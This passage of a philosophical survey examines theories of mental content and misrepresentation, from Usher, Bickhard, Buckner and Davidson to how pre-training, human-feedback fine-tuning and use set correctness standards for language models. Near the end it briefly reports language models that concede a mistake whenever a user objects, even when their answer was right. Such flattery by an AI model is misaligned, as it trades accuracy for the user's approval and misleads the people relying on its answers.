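### Usher: the best match among rivals

Marius Usher's "A Statistical Referential Theory of Content" (2001) tries to do without functions by comparing probabilities. Its idea is that a state refers to the class of things about which it carries the most information relative to rival classes. For each class, one can calculate

log₂ [P(state | class) / P(state)]

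which always equals the figure Skyrms lists for that class. Where Skyrms keeps the whole list as the content, Usher's approach picks a winner.

In the earlier example, the horse-state fires for all 500 horses and 50 of the 500 cows, so it fires for 55% of the animals. The figure is log₂(1/0.55) = 0.86 for horses and log₂(0.1/0.55) = −2.46 for cows. The state therefore refers to horses, and it is in error all 50 times a cow triggers it.

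The method can even handle alarms that are usually false. Suppose an animal hears 1,000 rustles, 20 caused by predators and 980 by wind. Its alarm goes off for all 20 predators and for 98 of the gusts, or 10%. That is 11.8% of all rustles, so the figure for predators is log₂(1/0.118), or 3.08, and the figure for wind is log₂(0.1/0.118), or −0.24. The alarm therefore refers to predators, although 83% of alarms are false.

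These calculations assume a list of classes. If cows at night form a class of their own, they have the same figure as horses, 0.86, because every one of them triggers the horse-state. The class "horse or cow at night" also has this figure. This is Birch's partition problem in another form. Limiting the list to natural kinds would exclude cows at night without appealing to a norm, but it would also exclude food and predators, which are not natural kinds and which seem to be the contents animals need most. If the list instead includes the classes whose differences matter to the animal, a practical standard determines which classes are on the list.

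In a large network, a candidate may also rank first by chance. Landau and Keren report a proof by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that larger models have more possible spurious correlations between their activations and the properties researchers are looking for. If content depends on the true probabilities, a coincidence in one set of inputs doesn't change it, but a researcher who ranks candidates on that set could still choose the wrong one.

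Lasting errors cause a further difficulty. Suppose an illness damages the person's eyesight, and the horse-state now fires for 60% of cows and only 40% of horses. If the person sees equal numbers of each, the figure is 0.26 for cows and −0.32 for horses. On Usher's account, the state now refers to cows, so most of the apparent errors are correct. Usher could keep the old content by using the probabilities from before the illness, but he would need a reason to prefer that period. Saying that the person's eyes were working properly then would appeal to what eyes are supposed to do.

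## Whether a system must be able to find and correct its own errors

Some philosophers argue that a state represents something for a system only if that system could find out that the state is wrong. They object that most of the theories so far explain only what an observer would count as an error. On these theories, the horse-state is false when a cow triggers it because of facts such as how natural selection shaped human eyesight, or which causes of the state depend on which others. The person at the window knows nothing about these facts.

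### Expectations that fail

Bickhard's *Interaction and Representation* calls this requirement system-detectable error. A frog that has snapped at a pebble cannot compare the pebble with the flies that shaped its ancestors' eyesight. Only an observer who already knows about the pebble and the frog's state and ancestry could. The frog can't detect its error on Fodor's theory either, because it can't work out which of its causal links depend on which others.

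Bickhard also thinks Fodor's conditions are too easy to meet. Suppose a transmitter molecule binds to a cell and sets off activity inside it, and a poison sets off the same activity by mimicking the transmitter. The poison works only because the transmitter does, not the other way round, so the case meets Fodor's conditions. But Bickhard sees no reason to say the cell has misrepresented anything.

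His positive argument is about learning. A system can learn from a mistake only if the mistake makes some difference inside it, so errors that only observers can detect could never guide its learning. He therefore proposes a mechanism that produces such a difference. For a frog, it might work like this:

1. The frog sees something small and dark. Its internal state makes certain actions available, such as flicking its tongue, much as a computer program can store the address of a routine without running it.
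2. The state also links each action to an internal condition that should follow. For the tongue flick, this could be the condition of the frog's nervous system after it swallows food.
3. The frog flicks its tongue.
4. Its nervous system either enters that condition or doesn't. If it doesn't, the expectation has failed, and this failure can change what the frog does next.

The expected outcome is inside the frog, so the frog can check it without a further representation of flies. But the expectation still has a correctness condition, since it holds only in surroundings where a tongue flick will lead to a swallow. Bickhard says the frog's state presupposes this condition without explicitly representing it.

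The frog can't tell from the failure what went wrong. It might not have swallowed anything because the target was a pellet or because a fly got away. Bickhard responds that more sophisticated systems have many connected expectations. A child who sees a toy block can expect to be able to pick it up, drop it or chew it, and each of these actions leaves the others available. These possibilities remain when the child puts the block in a toy box, but not when someone burns it. Bickhard thinks that representing an object, in its simplest form, means having a stable set of expectations like this.

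His argument against historical theories is less convincing. A driver can discover that a fuel gauge is wrong when the engine stops, without knowing who designed the gauge or why. Likewise, a frog's history could make one of its states represent food, and the taste of a pellet could then reveal that there is no food. A theory can therefore use history to determine what counts as an error and a separate mechanism to explain how the system detects it. *I Err, Therefore I Think* (2019) takes this approach by adding a model of error detection to teleosemantics.

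### Checking one source against another

That model relies on coherence. Suppose the person at the window has a state that represents a horse, and then hears the animal moo. The conflict between the two sources can cause the person to give up the first state. *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms* argues that if a mechanism includes such a check, the truth or falsity of a representation can causally affect what the system does.

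A system can make corrections without checking its own accuracy. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating when the temperature falls, but it doesn't check whether its reading is accurate. In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Bielecka and Miłkowski accept that some systems can adjust their internal models through simple feedback without being sensitive to what those models represent. They think that comparing a model with several sources of feedback does imply sensitivity to its accuracy. Even then, the sources can agree and still be wrong, since darkness in a field could mislead the eyes while a recording of a horse misleads the ears.

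Bielecka and Miłkowski also argue that we need misrepresentation to explain why sensible actions fail. Their example is Alice, who waits for the 9:05 bus to her university without knowing that the service ended the day before. Waiting won't get her there, so either she is bad at choosing means to her ends or she has the situation wrong, and she is not bad at choosing means. They say the same of a dog that looks for a bone in the garden after its owner has taken it away.

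This is a good argument for misrepresentation, but it doesn't show that Alice has to be able to detect her mistake. If the bus company closed and she died before finding out, her belief would still have been false. She would have to detect the mistake to learn to take another bus.

In *What does it mean to represent?*, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) built a small simulated network based on Bickhard's idea. One of its units stands for salt and becomes active when the network receives the input for something white. If the input for tasting then arrives without the input for saltiness, an error unit signals that something is missing. Another kind of error unit responds to things that should not be there. Together, the error units suppress the salt unit, so the network drops its hypothesis that the substance is salt.

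Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya contrast their network with a feed-forward network, which passes its input through the layers once and forms no expectations about further input. Suppose a feed-forward network estimates people's ages from photographs and has learned to rely on wrinkles. If it labels a young face with painted wrinkles as old, they say it has made no mistake from its own perspective, because it has correctly indicated wrinkles. But it is unclear how much more their own network can get wrong. It would accept any white substance that tasted salty, so it can detect that something is not white and salty, but not that it is a different compound that looks and tastes the same. To be wrong about salt itself, it would need either more expectations or another source of content.

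*Error detection is not necessary for representation* objects that the requirement has no good motivation and excludes some of the representations that scientists use to explain visual illusions. The Müller-Lyer illusion could be such a case. Two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after one has measured them. The person can detect the error with a ruler, but the part of the visual system that represents the lengths seems unable to. If the subsystem that contains a state must be able to correct it, the illusion involves no misrepresentation. If it is enough that the whole person can find the error, the illusion can still count as misrepresentation, but the requirement no longer tells us much about the subsystem.

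### Buckner: content as the destination of learning

In the theories above, a system's ability to detect error helps to make its states representations. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, also uses this ability to determine what the states represent. Theories based on past selection look back to whatever explains why a state exists. Buckner looks instead at what the state would come to track as the system learned from its failed predictions. In simplified form:

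- Suppose a state now responds to a set of features F in an environment E. Its content is the property F+ that properly functioning error correction is likely to make it indicate better in E, if it changes the state at all.

Buckner illustrates this with a neural network model of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in learning and memory. The network predicts its own next inputs. It has fewer units in its middle layer than in its input layer, so it cannot memorise every combination of features. After each prediction, it compares the prediction with the actual input and adjusts its connections to reduce the difference. This pushes apart the patterns for things that lead to different outcomes and merges those for things that lead to the same outcome. Over time, the patterns settle on clusters of features that reliably occur together, and in Buckner's view these often correspond to natural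 kinds such as ducks.

It may seem that the system needs to know what its state is about before it can tell that the state is wrong, or that a future content would have to cause a present correction. Buckner replies that the system compares only its present predictions with its present inputs. Suppose that when an animal sees the shape of a duck, it expects quacking with a strength of 0.9, and that after each encounter it updates this strength as follows:

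new strength = old strength + 0.2 × (outcome − old strength)

The outcome is 1 if the animal hears quacking and 0 if it doesn't. After one silent wooden decoy, the strength falls to 0.72, and after a second to about 0.58. The animal relies less on shape alone and may start to use other cues. Repeated corrections can make it better at telling ducks from decoys, even though nothing in the formula refers to ducks.

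Buckner's daughter, aged three, saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a big kitty. She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so a theory based only on her abilities would give her mental state the content "cat or tiger", which would make her right. Buckner says the state already meant "cat", because she was going to learn the difference once she discovered such mistakes. A teleosemanticist could reach the same conclusion on the grounds that only cats had helped her form the state. The theories differ more clearly if we imagine two children who acquired the state in the same way, one of whom then loses all ability to revise it. Their histories support the same content, but on Buckner's theory only the child who can still learn has a state of this kind that means "cat".

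For the same reason, Buckner holds that frogs that would snap at pellets indefinitely don't have forward-looking contents, although he allows that their states may have simpler contents. His motto is "fool me indefinitely, shame on my contents". He takes the idea from Fodor, who remarked that he and Macbeth can recover from their mistakes, while a frog can't.

The theory has a practical use in animal psychology. In an experiment by Hare and colleagues, low-ranking chimpanzees were more likely to take food that a dominant rival couldn't see. Researchers disagree about whether the chimpanzees represented what the rival saw or only its line of gaze. Buckner suggests testing whether an animal can start to use cues that have nothing to do with gaze. He and two colleagues tried this with ravens, which behave differently when another raven can watch them hide food. The ravens first learned to watch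 through a peephole as an experimenter hid food, so that they could steal it. Later they hid food themselves next to an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They behaved as they did when a rival was in view, though they couldn't see one and had never hidden food near a peephole before.

This result counts against the view that the ravens relied only on a fixed list of gaze cues. It is weaker evidence that they represented seeing, because they would behave the same way if they instead represented "there is an opening between my food and a place where a rival may be". Buckner would need more experiments to determine which of these contents further learning would favour.

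The definition also makes content depend on the environment. If the child moved to a place with tigers and no cats, corrections might lead her state towards tigers, and it is unclear when its content would change. The theory also still relies on norms, since it refers to *properly functioning* error correction. An illness could make a child's learning drift in the wrong direction, and the theory needs an account of what makes that direction wrong. If that account appeals to the history of the learning mechanism, it still has trouble with Swampman, who has no such history.

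A further difficulty is that Buckner's theory allows for errors that learning would remove, but not for the reliable errors Mendelovici describes, which would persist however much we learned. If nothing is really coloured, but seeing things as coloured never leads to a failed prediction, then no correction will ever move our colour experience towards the truth. On Buckner's theory, that experience would represent whatever it reliably indicates, so we would not be mistaken.

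### Knowing that one can be wrong

Having beliefs may take more than detecting failed expectations. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that nobody can have a belief without understanding that beliefs can be false. In "Rational Animals" (1982), he describes someone who believes there is a coin in his pocket and is surprised to find none. Davidson thinks such surprise requires noticing a contrast between what one believed and how things are, and so requires having the concept of a belief.

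Murphy's notes *Donald Davidson* illustrate the view with the hammer orchid, part of which resembles a female wasp, so male wasps try to mate with it. A man who tried to mate with a plant that looked like a woman could have mistaken it for a woman, and could later recognise his mistake. The wasp just behaves this way, and on Davidson's view it has no belief that could be mistaken.

Davidson also connected this concept with language. In *Davidson on Believers*, Roskies (2015) sets out one version of his reasoning under the heading *Davidson's Master Argument*. In outline, a creature with attitudes such as hopes and fears must have beliefs, a creature with beliefs must have the concept of objective truth, and only creatures with language have that concept. Davidson supported the last step with what he called triangulation, in which two creatures respond to the same object and to each other.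 Murphy imagines two monkeys, one of which reacts to a lion in poor light as if it were a gazelle, while the other can see both the lion and the inappropriate reaction. A monkey on its own might get hurt, but Davidson thought it could never get the idea that its response was incorrect.

John Haugeland argued in "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998) that being answerable to objects requires commitment to the standards that make them the objects they are. A chess player who sees a bishop move like a knight has to find out whether it was an illusion, an illegal move or a sign that the game isn't chess. Similarly, scientists who get a seemingly impossible result can't immediately dismiss either the result or the theory that rules it out. On this view, a system must both register a mismatch and refuse to tolerate it.

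Brian Cantwell Smith applied a similar idea to computers in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguished reckoning, the kind of calculation that computers do well, from judgement, which requires a commitment to the world itself. A system capable of judgement would have to distinguish the world from its own representation of it and revise the representation when the two conflict. Smith thought that the AI systems of the time did not do this.

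Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) and *Evolving Enactivism* (2017) that, among animals, only humans have mental contents that can be true or false. They think such contents arise only with social practices in which people make claims and hold one another to shared standards. They accept that natural selection can direct a frog's behaviour at flies, but deny that this gives the frog's state a correctness condition. On their view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has missed what its behaviour is directed at, but it hasn't represented anything falsely.

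### Infants and other animals

These views seem to deny too much to creatures that can't talk. They imply that a one-year-old who looks for a toy in the wrong box has no false belief, and neither does Bielecka and Miłkowski's dog, because they don't have a language or take part in a practice of making claims. Bielecka and Miłkowski report that Burge thinks Davidson's view over-intellectualises the mind.

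Davidson could answer that he was denying animals beliefs, not intelligence or perception. Hutto and Myin could reply similarly, since they allow that animals perceive and pursue things without representing them. On their view, the dog goes to that spot in the garden because its past dealings with the bone have prepared it to, and it stops when it finds nothing. But this doesn't explain why the dog would have gone to the gate if it had buried the bone there. One could add that its past dealings would then have prepared it differently. But the more such cases the explanation has to cover, the more it resembles an account of where the dog takes the bone to be.

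Roskies makes the more specific objection that Davidson's argument relies on an ambiguity in "having a concept of belief." The phrase could mean having a full theory of other minds, being able to attribute some mental states, or just having a sense that the world is independent of oneself. She argues, partly from research on children and animals, that at least one premise is false on each reading. The premises are all true only if the phrase changes meaning between them, and then the conclusion doesn't follow. The fuller concept seems too much to require of every believer, while a sense of an independent world doesn't obviously depend on language.

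Davidson's and Haugeland's demands make more sense as conditions on reflective belief and scientific judgement than as conditions on all representation. They describe what adult humans can do once they recognise an error. They give no reason to think that a dog, or a person's visual system, cannot be in error.

### When a language model revises its answer

A language model can withdraw an answer because it has reread its own text, because a user has objected, or because some code it wrote has failed a test. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, explains why these cases differ. The paper considers arrangements, each consisting of a model together with whatever records, tools and reviewers can affect its output. An arrangement can correct an error only if, at least to some degree:

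- the relevant facts can reach it;
- it can register a mismatch between the facts and the output;
- the check doesn't just repeat the original error;
- the mismatch is specific enough to guide a response;
- the arrangement can then make a timely change that improves the output.

In the table, two of these conditions are applied to four kinds of revision.

| What leads to the revision | Can the relevant fact reach the arrangement? | Is the check independent of the original answer? |
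|---|---|---|
| The model rereads its answer | Only if the text or the model's training already supplied it | Often not, because the same model makes both judgements |
| A user objects but gives no evidence | Only if the user knows it | It depends on why the user objects |
| A user gives a correct counterexample | Yes | Yes |
| The model's code fails a test | Yes, for whatever the test covers | Yes, unless the test contains the same misunderstanding |

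Experiments suggest that the independence of the check matters. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4 did worse on school mathematics problems after reviewing its answers without outside feedback. Earlier studies had reported gains partly because they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. Models have improved greatly since then, so the finding may not hold for current ones. Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that many models often failed to correct an error in their own text but corrected the same error when it was presented as a user's. Adding the word "Wait" after the error greatly reduced the problem, so the models had the information they needed to find the mistake but often didn't use it.

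A second model can help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. A checker answers the same questions, also gets 100 wrong, and flags every disagreement. If 80 of its mistakes are the same as the model's, it will flag only 20 of the model's wrong answers. If only 10 are the same, it will flag 90. But it will also flag 90 correct answers, and if the system simply adopts the checker's answer each time, it will still make 100 mistakes. The total falls only if something else, such as a reliable record, settles the disagreements. In that case, 80 mistakes remain if the two models share 80, and 10 remain if they share 10.

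According to Reynolds, training on text or against automatic checks can preserve the effects of past corrections, but cannot by itself let a newly discovered fact change today's answer. A correct counterexample from a user can change it, though without stored memory the correction is lost when the conversation ends. The paper is a conceptual argument about what such arrangements can do, and it presents its more detailed claims as predictions that still need tests on real models. Its simulations only check whether the proposed method for comparing these predictions with those of rival accounts works as intended.

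Bickhard ties having content to being able to detect error, but Reynolds accepts that a model's states could have contents and correctness conditions even if nothing in the arrangement could detect a new error. When a reviewer does detect one, the arrangement has a means of correction that the model lacks. For Bickhard, a correction that depends on the reviewer's knowledge would be an outside judgement, which can't make a state represent something for the model itself.

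A failed test of the model's own code comes closer to what Bickhard requires. The model writes a function, tests it, receives an error message and changes the function. But this sequence doesn't show that the model expected the test to succeed. It may have learned from many examples that code changes follow error messages, in which case it would respond the same way whether or not it had expected success. One could compare its responses to failures it has good reason to expect, such as those from a test it deliberately wrote to fail, with its responses to other failures. If it responded the same way to both, its revisions would be poor evidence of a failed expectation.

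The earlier example, "The two runs", raises a related difficulty. Suppose the model's activation at "runs" is the kind that accompanies verbs, and the next word is "were". In the usual design, the model does not change the activation at "runs" and can only produce different activations at "were" and afterwards. The later activations might represent "runs" as a noun, and so correct the mistake for the rest of the sentence, but the original activation remains available to later steps.

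Buckner's theory is harder to apply to a deployed model, because the model's weights no longer change. His definition doesn't specify which changes count as revision for a language model. If revision requires changes to the weights, the model resembles the frog that can't learn to ignore pellets. If changes within a conversation count, the content of a state might depend on what the model would come to track after more conversation and tool results.

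The stronger requirements are harder to test by watching a model revise. A model can use the words "true" and "mistaken" correctly and admit that it was wrong, which looks like the understanding Davidson asked for. But if it admits a mistake whenever a user objects, even when its answer was right, the admission depends on the user's disapproval rather than the facts. Reynolds describes such flattery as accurate tracking of the wrong target. Haugeland and Smith would want the model to keep a correct answer under pressure and abandon it when the evidence changes. Even a model that did both reliably might not satisfy them, since a well-designed checking procedure could produce the same behaviour without a commitment to getting things right. Hutto and Myin's condition concerns participation in a social practice. People already treat a model's statements as claims that can be false, but they still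 dispute whether the model takes part in that practice or only produces sentences that people use in it.

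## What training sets as the standard for a language model

A language model can withdraw a right answer or stand by a wrong one. Whether an answer is wrong depends on what the model's states are supposed to match. Philosophers who derive content from learning look for this standard in the model's training, because training explains why the model has the states it has. Most chatbots are trained in two stages. During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text, its corpus. During fine-tuning, its developers train it further towards a narrower goal, such as giving answers that people prefer. An answer can meet the standard of one stage but not the other.

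### A falsehood that most texts repeat

Suppose 1,000 texts in a corpus contain the words "The capital of Australia is". The capital is Canberra, but 700 of these texts continue with "Sydney" and 300 with "Canberra". Suppose also that each name is a single token, and that nothing earlier in a text helps predict which name will follow.

With the usual negative-logarithm loss, the average over all 1,000 texts is the cross-entropy:

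loss = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

Here q is the probability of "Sydney" and 1 − q is the probability of "Canberra". The formula uses natural logarithms, so the result is in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

| Probability of "Sydney" | Probability of "Canberra" | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 1.39 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.61 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1% | 99% | 3.23 |

The loss is lowest when the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 70%, which is its frequency in the corpus. A model that gives the true answer a probability of 99% is right about Australia, but its loss is 3.23, more than five times the minimum. Its loss is even higher than that of a model that gives the false answer a probability of almost 100%.

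Further training would remove the correct answer. A language model calculates a score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the average loss with respect to a token's score is the token's probability minus its frequency. If "Sydney" has a probability of 1% and a frequency of 70%, the derivative is 0.01 − 0.70 = −0.69, so the training program pushes the score up until the probability reaches 70%. The calculation doesn't use the location of the Australian parliament. A chatbot that always outputs its most probable token would then answer "Sydney" every time.

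A teleosemanticist can treat the loss as the source of a descriptive norm, rather than as just one way of measuring a model, because reductions in the loss explain why the model has its present weights. One could also measure the model against an atlas, but a match with the atlas doesn't explain the weights.

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) applies Shea's account, on which a system's tasks are the outcomes that its history has stabilised. Pre-training stabilises a disposition to produce probable continuations, whether or not they are true. Williams gives the example of Poland moving its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, while nobody retrains the model and most people go on writing "Warsaw" for a time. The answer "Warsaw" is then a failure if the model's task is to identify capitals, but still a success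 if its task is to predict what people write.

### States about text

One conclusion is that the states of a pre-trained model are only about text. A thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller supports this conclusion. In it, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands, learns which messages usually follow which, and begins to impersonate one of the islanders. It can reply plausibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never come across a coconut and has no way to connect the word with one.

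Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* (2026), works out what the states would then represent. According to an Umeå University notice for a talk of the same title, the algorithm under study is Word2Vec, an early and widely used method that gives each word a list of numbers, its embedding. In one version, a small network uses a word's embedding to predict which words occur near it, and training adjusts the numbers when the predictions are poor. Mallory applies a theory that, like Millikan's, starts from the consumer of a representation. He concludes that embeddings are "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's term for those that both describe how things are and direct what to do about it. Embeddings describe the contexts in which words appear. Differences between embeddings correspond to differences in those contexts, much as changes in a bee's dance correspond to changes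 in the location of the nectar.

On this view, a state that leads the model to give "Sydney" a probability of 70% is not mistaken. The model could still be wrong about text. If it gave "Sydney" 90%, it would overestimate how often people write it, and a word that occurs only a few times in the corpus may have an embedding that predicts the wrong neighbouring words. It is less clear which texts these states are about. If 70% is a quirk of this corpus and only 20% of writers in general say "Sydney", the state is accurate about the corpus but inaccurate about English.

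*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* likewise concludes that the activations of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together. In *What Do Language Models Model?*, Klein (2025) makes the related claim that whole models are models of their training corpus, but he argues mainly from the networks' architecture rather than from how training scores them.

These views fit the arithmetic well, but the states that result from training need not be only about text just because training scores only text. Natural selection favors frogs only according to the offspring they leave, yet a frog's visual state can be about flies because tracking flies was a means of having offspring. Similarly, whether a language model's states are about the world depends on whether tracking the world was a means of predicting text.

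### When accuracy helps prediction

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that the standard training sets for a language model sometimes involves the world. They ask how a network's internal states could be about things in the world without depending on people's interpretations. They answer, much as Dretske did, that a state must carry information about the thing, perhaps indirectly, and have the function of doing so. They distinguish a model's proximate function, to predict the next token, from ultimate functions that involve the world.

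They argue from efficiency. Suppose there are 200 countries and 50 ways to state a country's capital. A network could memorise all 10,000 sentences, or store the 200 country-capital pairs and the 50 sentence patterns. The second method takes up far less of the network and also covers sentences that never appeared in training. They add that minimising the loss is mathematically equivalent to finding the most compact encoding of the text, and that for text about a structured part of the world, this encoding follows the causes that produced the text.

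They present this as the more tentative of their two arguments and limit it to certain domains. Their best case is a network that learned to predict moves from transcripts of the board game Othello and developed states that track the board. Legal moves depend on the position, so a network that tracks the position can predict them. Tracking the facts doesn't help prediction in this way in the Australian example, because the text contradicts them in 700 cases out of 1,000. A compact table of capitals that minimised the loss on these sentences would contain the entry "Australia: Sydney 70%, Canberra 30%". Efficiency could explain why the network would separate the pairing from the wording, but not why it would store the true pairing.

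Other sentences in the corpus could supply that reason. They may describe where the Australian parliament sits and where foreign governments have their embassies, and a state that links Australia's government with Canberra would help to predict those descriptions. The 1,000 texts may also contain clues to which city they name. If all 300 correct ones come from reference works and the rest from casual posts, a model that can recognise the source can bring its loss close to zero. Williams describes a mechanism that would suit such a case. To continue a text by someone who knows little geography, a model might start from a representation of the actual capitals and then shift its answer away from the truth. "Sydney" would then be a good prediction even though it makes the sentence false, and the state that represents the capital would still be accurate.

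But a state that represented what reference works say would have served the model equally well. If every reference work contained the same error, training would favour the error. As with the antelopes' haemoglobin, the effects form a chain, in which the facts influenced the reference works and agreeing with the reference works lowered the loss. Neander's rule for choosing the more distant item doesn't help here, because it requires that responding to the text was a means of responding to the world. Pre-training rewards a response to the world only as a means of predicting text.

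### Fine-tuning on what people prefer

The main argument in *The Vector Grounding Problem* appeals to fine-tuning. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and its ratings are used to train the language model. Developers may ask the people comparing answers to consider whether each one is accurate. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that states which helped the model give accurate answers then persist because they carried information about the world, and that this gives them the function of carrying it. The states keep this function even if the model often gives false answers. The claim covers only subjects on which the fine-tuning emphasised accuracy.

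Williams agrees that the two stages set different tasks. Fine-tuning tends to eliminate false answers because they are false, so the answer "Sydney" then counts as a failure even if it is still the most probable continuation in the corpus.

What the procedure responds to directly, however, is people's preferences. Suppose 80% of them prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney". In the usual statistical model of preferences, the difference between the two rewards is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Developers normally balance the reward against a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained model, and the best compromise is

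new odds = old odds × e^(difference in reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.5, the odds of "Canberra" against "Sydney" rise from 3:7 to 48:7, a probability of 87%. If 80% of the people had preferred "Sydney" instead, the same procedure would have lowered the probability of "Canberra" from 30% to under 3%.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations towards human beliefs, as people express them in texts and ratings, rather than towards the world. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) similarly objects that a model only inherits its connection to the world and lacks the direct coupling that teleosemantics describes in nature.

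The point about inheritance is not decisive because, as Coelho Mollo and Millière reply, most people have never had contact with enriched uranium and have learned about it only from others, yet their thoughts are about uranium. The standard's dependence on other people's minds is not a problem here either. It was an objection to Dretske's use of a teacher because he was trying to explain how there could be any content at all. Someone who wants to explain only the states of a language model can take the contents of human beliefs for granted.

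The point about beliefs is harder to answer, and whether the model misrepresents the capital may depend on how it stores its answers. Suppose most raters check the facts, but nearly all of them wrongly believe that Sydney is Australia's capital and don't look it up. If the model uses one mechanism for all capitals, that mechanism was rewarded mostly on questions where the raters had the facts right. One can then say that its function is to track capitals, and that the raters taught it one error. If the model instead has a separate association between "Australia" and "Sydney", that association was rewarded only because of the raters' mistake, and nothing in its history connects it to Canberra. A historical theory would then have no basis for calling it a false representation of the capital, even though the answer is false.

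Some training depends much less on anyone's opinion. A program can run code a model has written and reward the model only if the code passes a test. The test may be poor, but its result doesn't depend on what anyone believes. In a later blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to systems that control robots. Training links these systems' perception and action to success, so some states persist because they help the system bring about a result in the world. For a question about the capital of Australia, an automatic check would compare the model's answer with a key that someone has compiled, so the standard is only as good as the source that person used.

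All these accounts make the standard for a system depend heavily on its history. A thought experiment in *The Vector Grounding Problem* again involves two networks with the same weights. One has gone through both stages of training, while the other has reached those weights by coincidence through pre-training alone. Both would answer "Sydney". If the whole system's task is what its training stabilised, the first network has failed and the second may have succeeded. But a person who got this wrong answer from the second network would probably still think it had failed.

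### Standards from designers and users

That complaint suggests another source for the standard. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that AI systems are artefacts, and that their functions depend on the people who make and use them. A system has what the paper calls a deployment function if people design, deploy or use it to do something. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions therefore has the function of answering them, whatever its training rewarded. On this view, the answer "Sydney" is a failure for both networks in the thought experiment.

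It is harder to extend this to the parts of a network. Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers don't have the necessary beliefs about what the components do. *Doing without etiological functions* replies with the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans knew nothing about these structures. The minerals still had the function of forming them, on this view, because that was how they contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete. In the same way:

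- A component has the function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F.

A component that contributes by carrying information about capitals thus has the function of carrying that information, and it misrepresents if it fails to do so. Cummins's theory had a problem with permanent faults, which this account avoids for the system as a whole because users still want correct answers from a chatbot that never gives them. The problem can return for a component that has never made its contribution. A component that is wrong only about Australia has a function because of its work on other countries, but one that has always been wrong about every country contributes nothing, so the definition gives it no function that it could fail to perform.

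The account also allows the same activation to be right for one user and wrong for another. A teacher studying people's mistakes could use the model to find the most common answer, and "Sydney" would then be correct. *Doing without etiological functions* treats this dependence on use as an advantage, because researchers who study the insides of networks usually want to explain how well a model performs its present tasks. That is reasonable for diagnosing a fault. But the later layers respond to the activation in the same way whatever the teacher's purpose, so content that changes with the user's purpose does little to explain what the network does next.

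In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant combines the makers' role with the view that the subject matter is text. He argues that a language model represents a class of appropriate linguistic production that its makers construct. The answer "Sydney" is then wrong if the makers' idea of an appropriate answer excludes falsehoods about capitals. This account applies to the model as a whole and doesn't yet assign content to any state inside it.

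### Cappelen and Dever: content from outside the system

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also look outside the model, but more to its causal connections than to anyone's purposes. As externalists, they hold that content depends partly on a system's surroundings and history. The best-known externalist theory is Kripke's account of names, which says that a name refers to its bearer because a chain of speakers leads back to them. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* recounts his point that a person can refer to Einstein even if their only belief about him is that he invented the atomic bomb. That belief is a false one about Einstein, not a true one about somebody else.

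Cappelen and Dever's main example is a program that assesses loan applications and rejects one from a woman called Lucie. They argue that the program's history connects its output to risk, so the output can mean she is a high risk even if the program calculates it in a way no human would. Theories like Kripke's include details that apply only to people, such as a speaker's intention to use a name as others do. Cappelen and Dever propose replacing these details with a more abstract description that an AI system could also satisfy.

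This account can explain the false answer. If the model's state for Australia originated in texts about Australia, it is about Australia no matter how many falsehoods those texts contained, and "Sydney" is a mistake about that country. The 70% makes no difference, because the frequency of true sentences doesn't affect what the state refers to. But an error requires more than reference to Australia and to Sydney. Something must also combine the two into a claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Cappelen and Dever use functions to explain this step, so the choice between training and use matters again.

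Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a word in a model's output refers to whatever figures in the word's "natural history", so that "water" refers to H₂O. Ostertag (2025) replies in *Language Models and Externalism* that a word's natural history does not generally ground the word's reference.

### From the answer to the states behind it

Much of this is easier to accept for sentences than for activations. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is a false sentence of English no matter what produces it. Reynolds makes the point with "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead", which has the same truth conditions whether it comes from a calibrated instrument or from a model that has learned that laboratory reports typically contain such numbers. An activation in a middle layer doesn't belong to a public language, so it can't get its truth conditions from one.

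It also can't simply adopt the standard for the answer. Suppose everyone agrees that the model should name the true capital, and it outputs "Sydney". This could happen in at least three ways.

| What happens inside the model | Does a state misrepresent the capital? |
|---|---|
| A state represents Sydney as the capital, and later layers use it | Yes |
| A state represents Canberra as the capital, but later layers favour the more common phrase | No |
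| No state represents the capital, and "capital" and "Australia" together just raise the score for "Sydney" | No |

The training signal doesn't settle which of these has happened. For each activation, the procedure that adjusts the weights calculates how much the loss would change if that activation were slightly higher. The result depends on how the activation affects the output, so it would be the same whether the activation stood for a capital, a common phrase or nothing at all.

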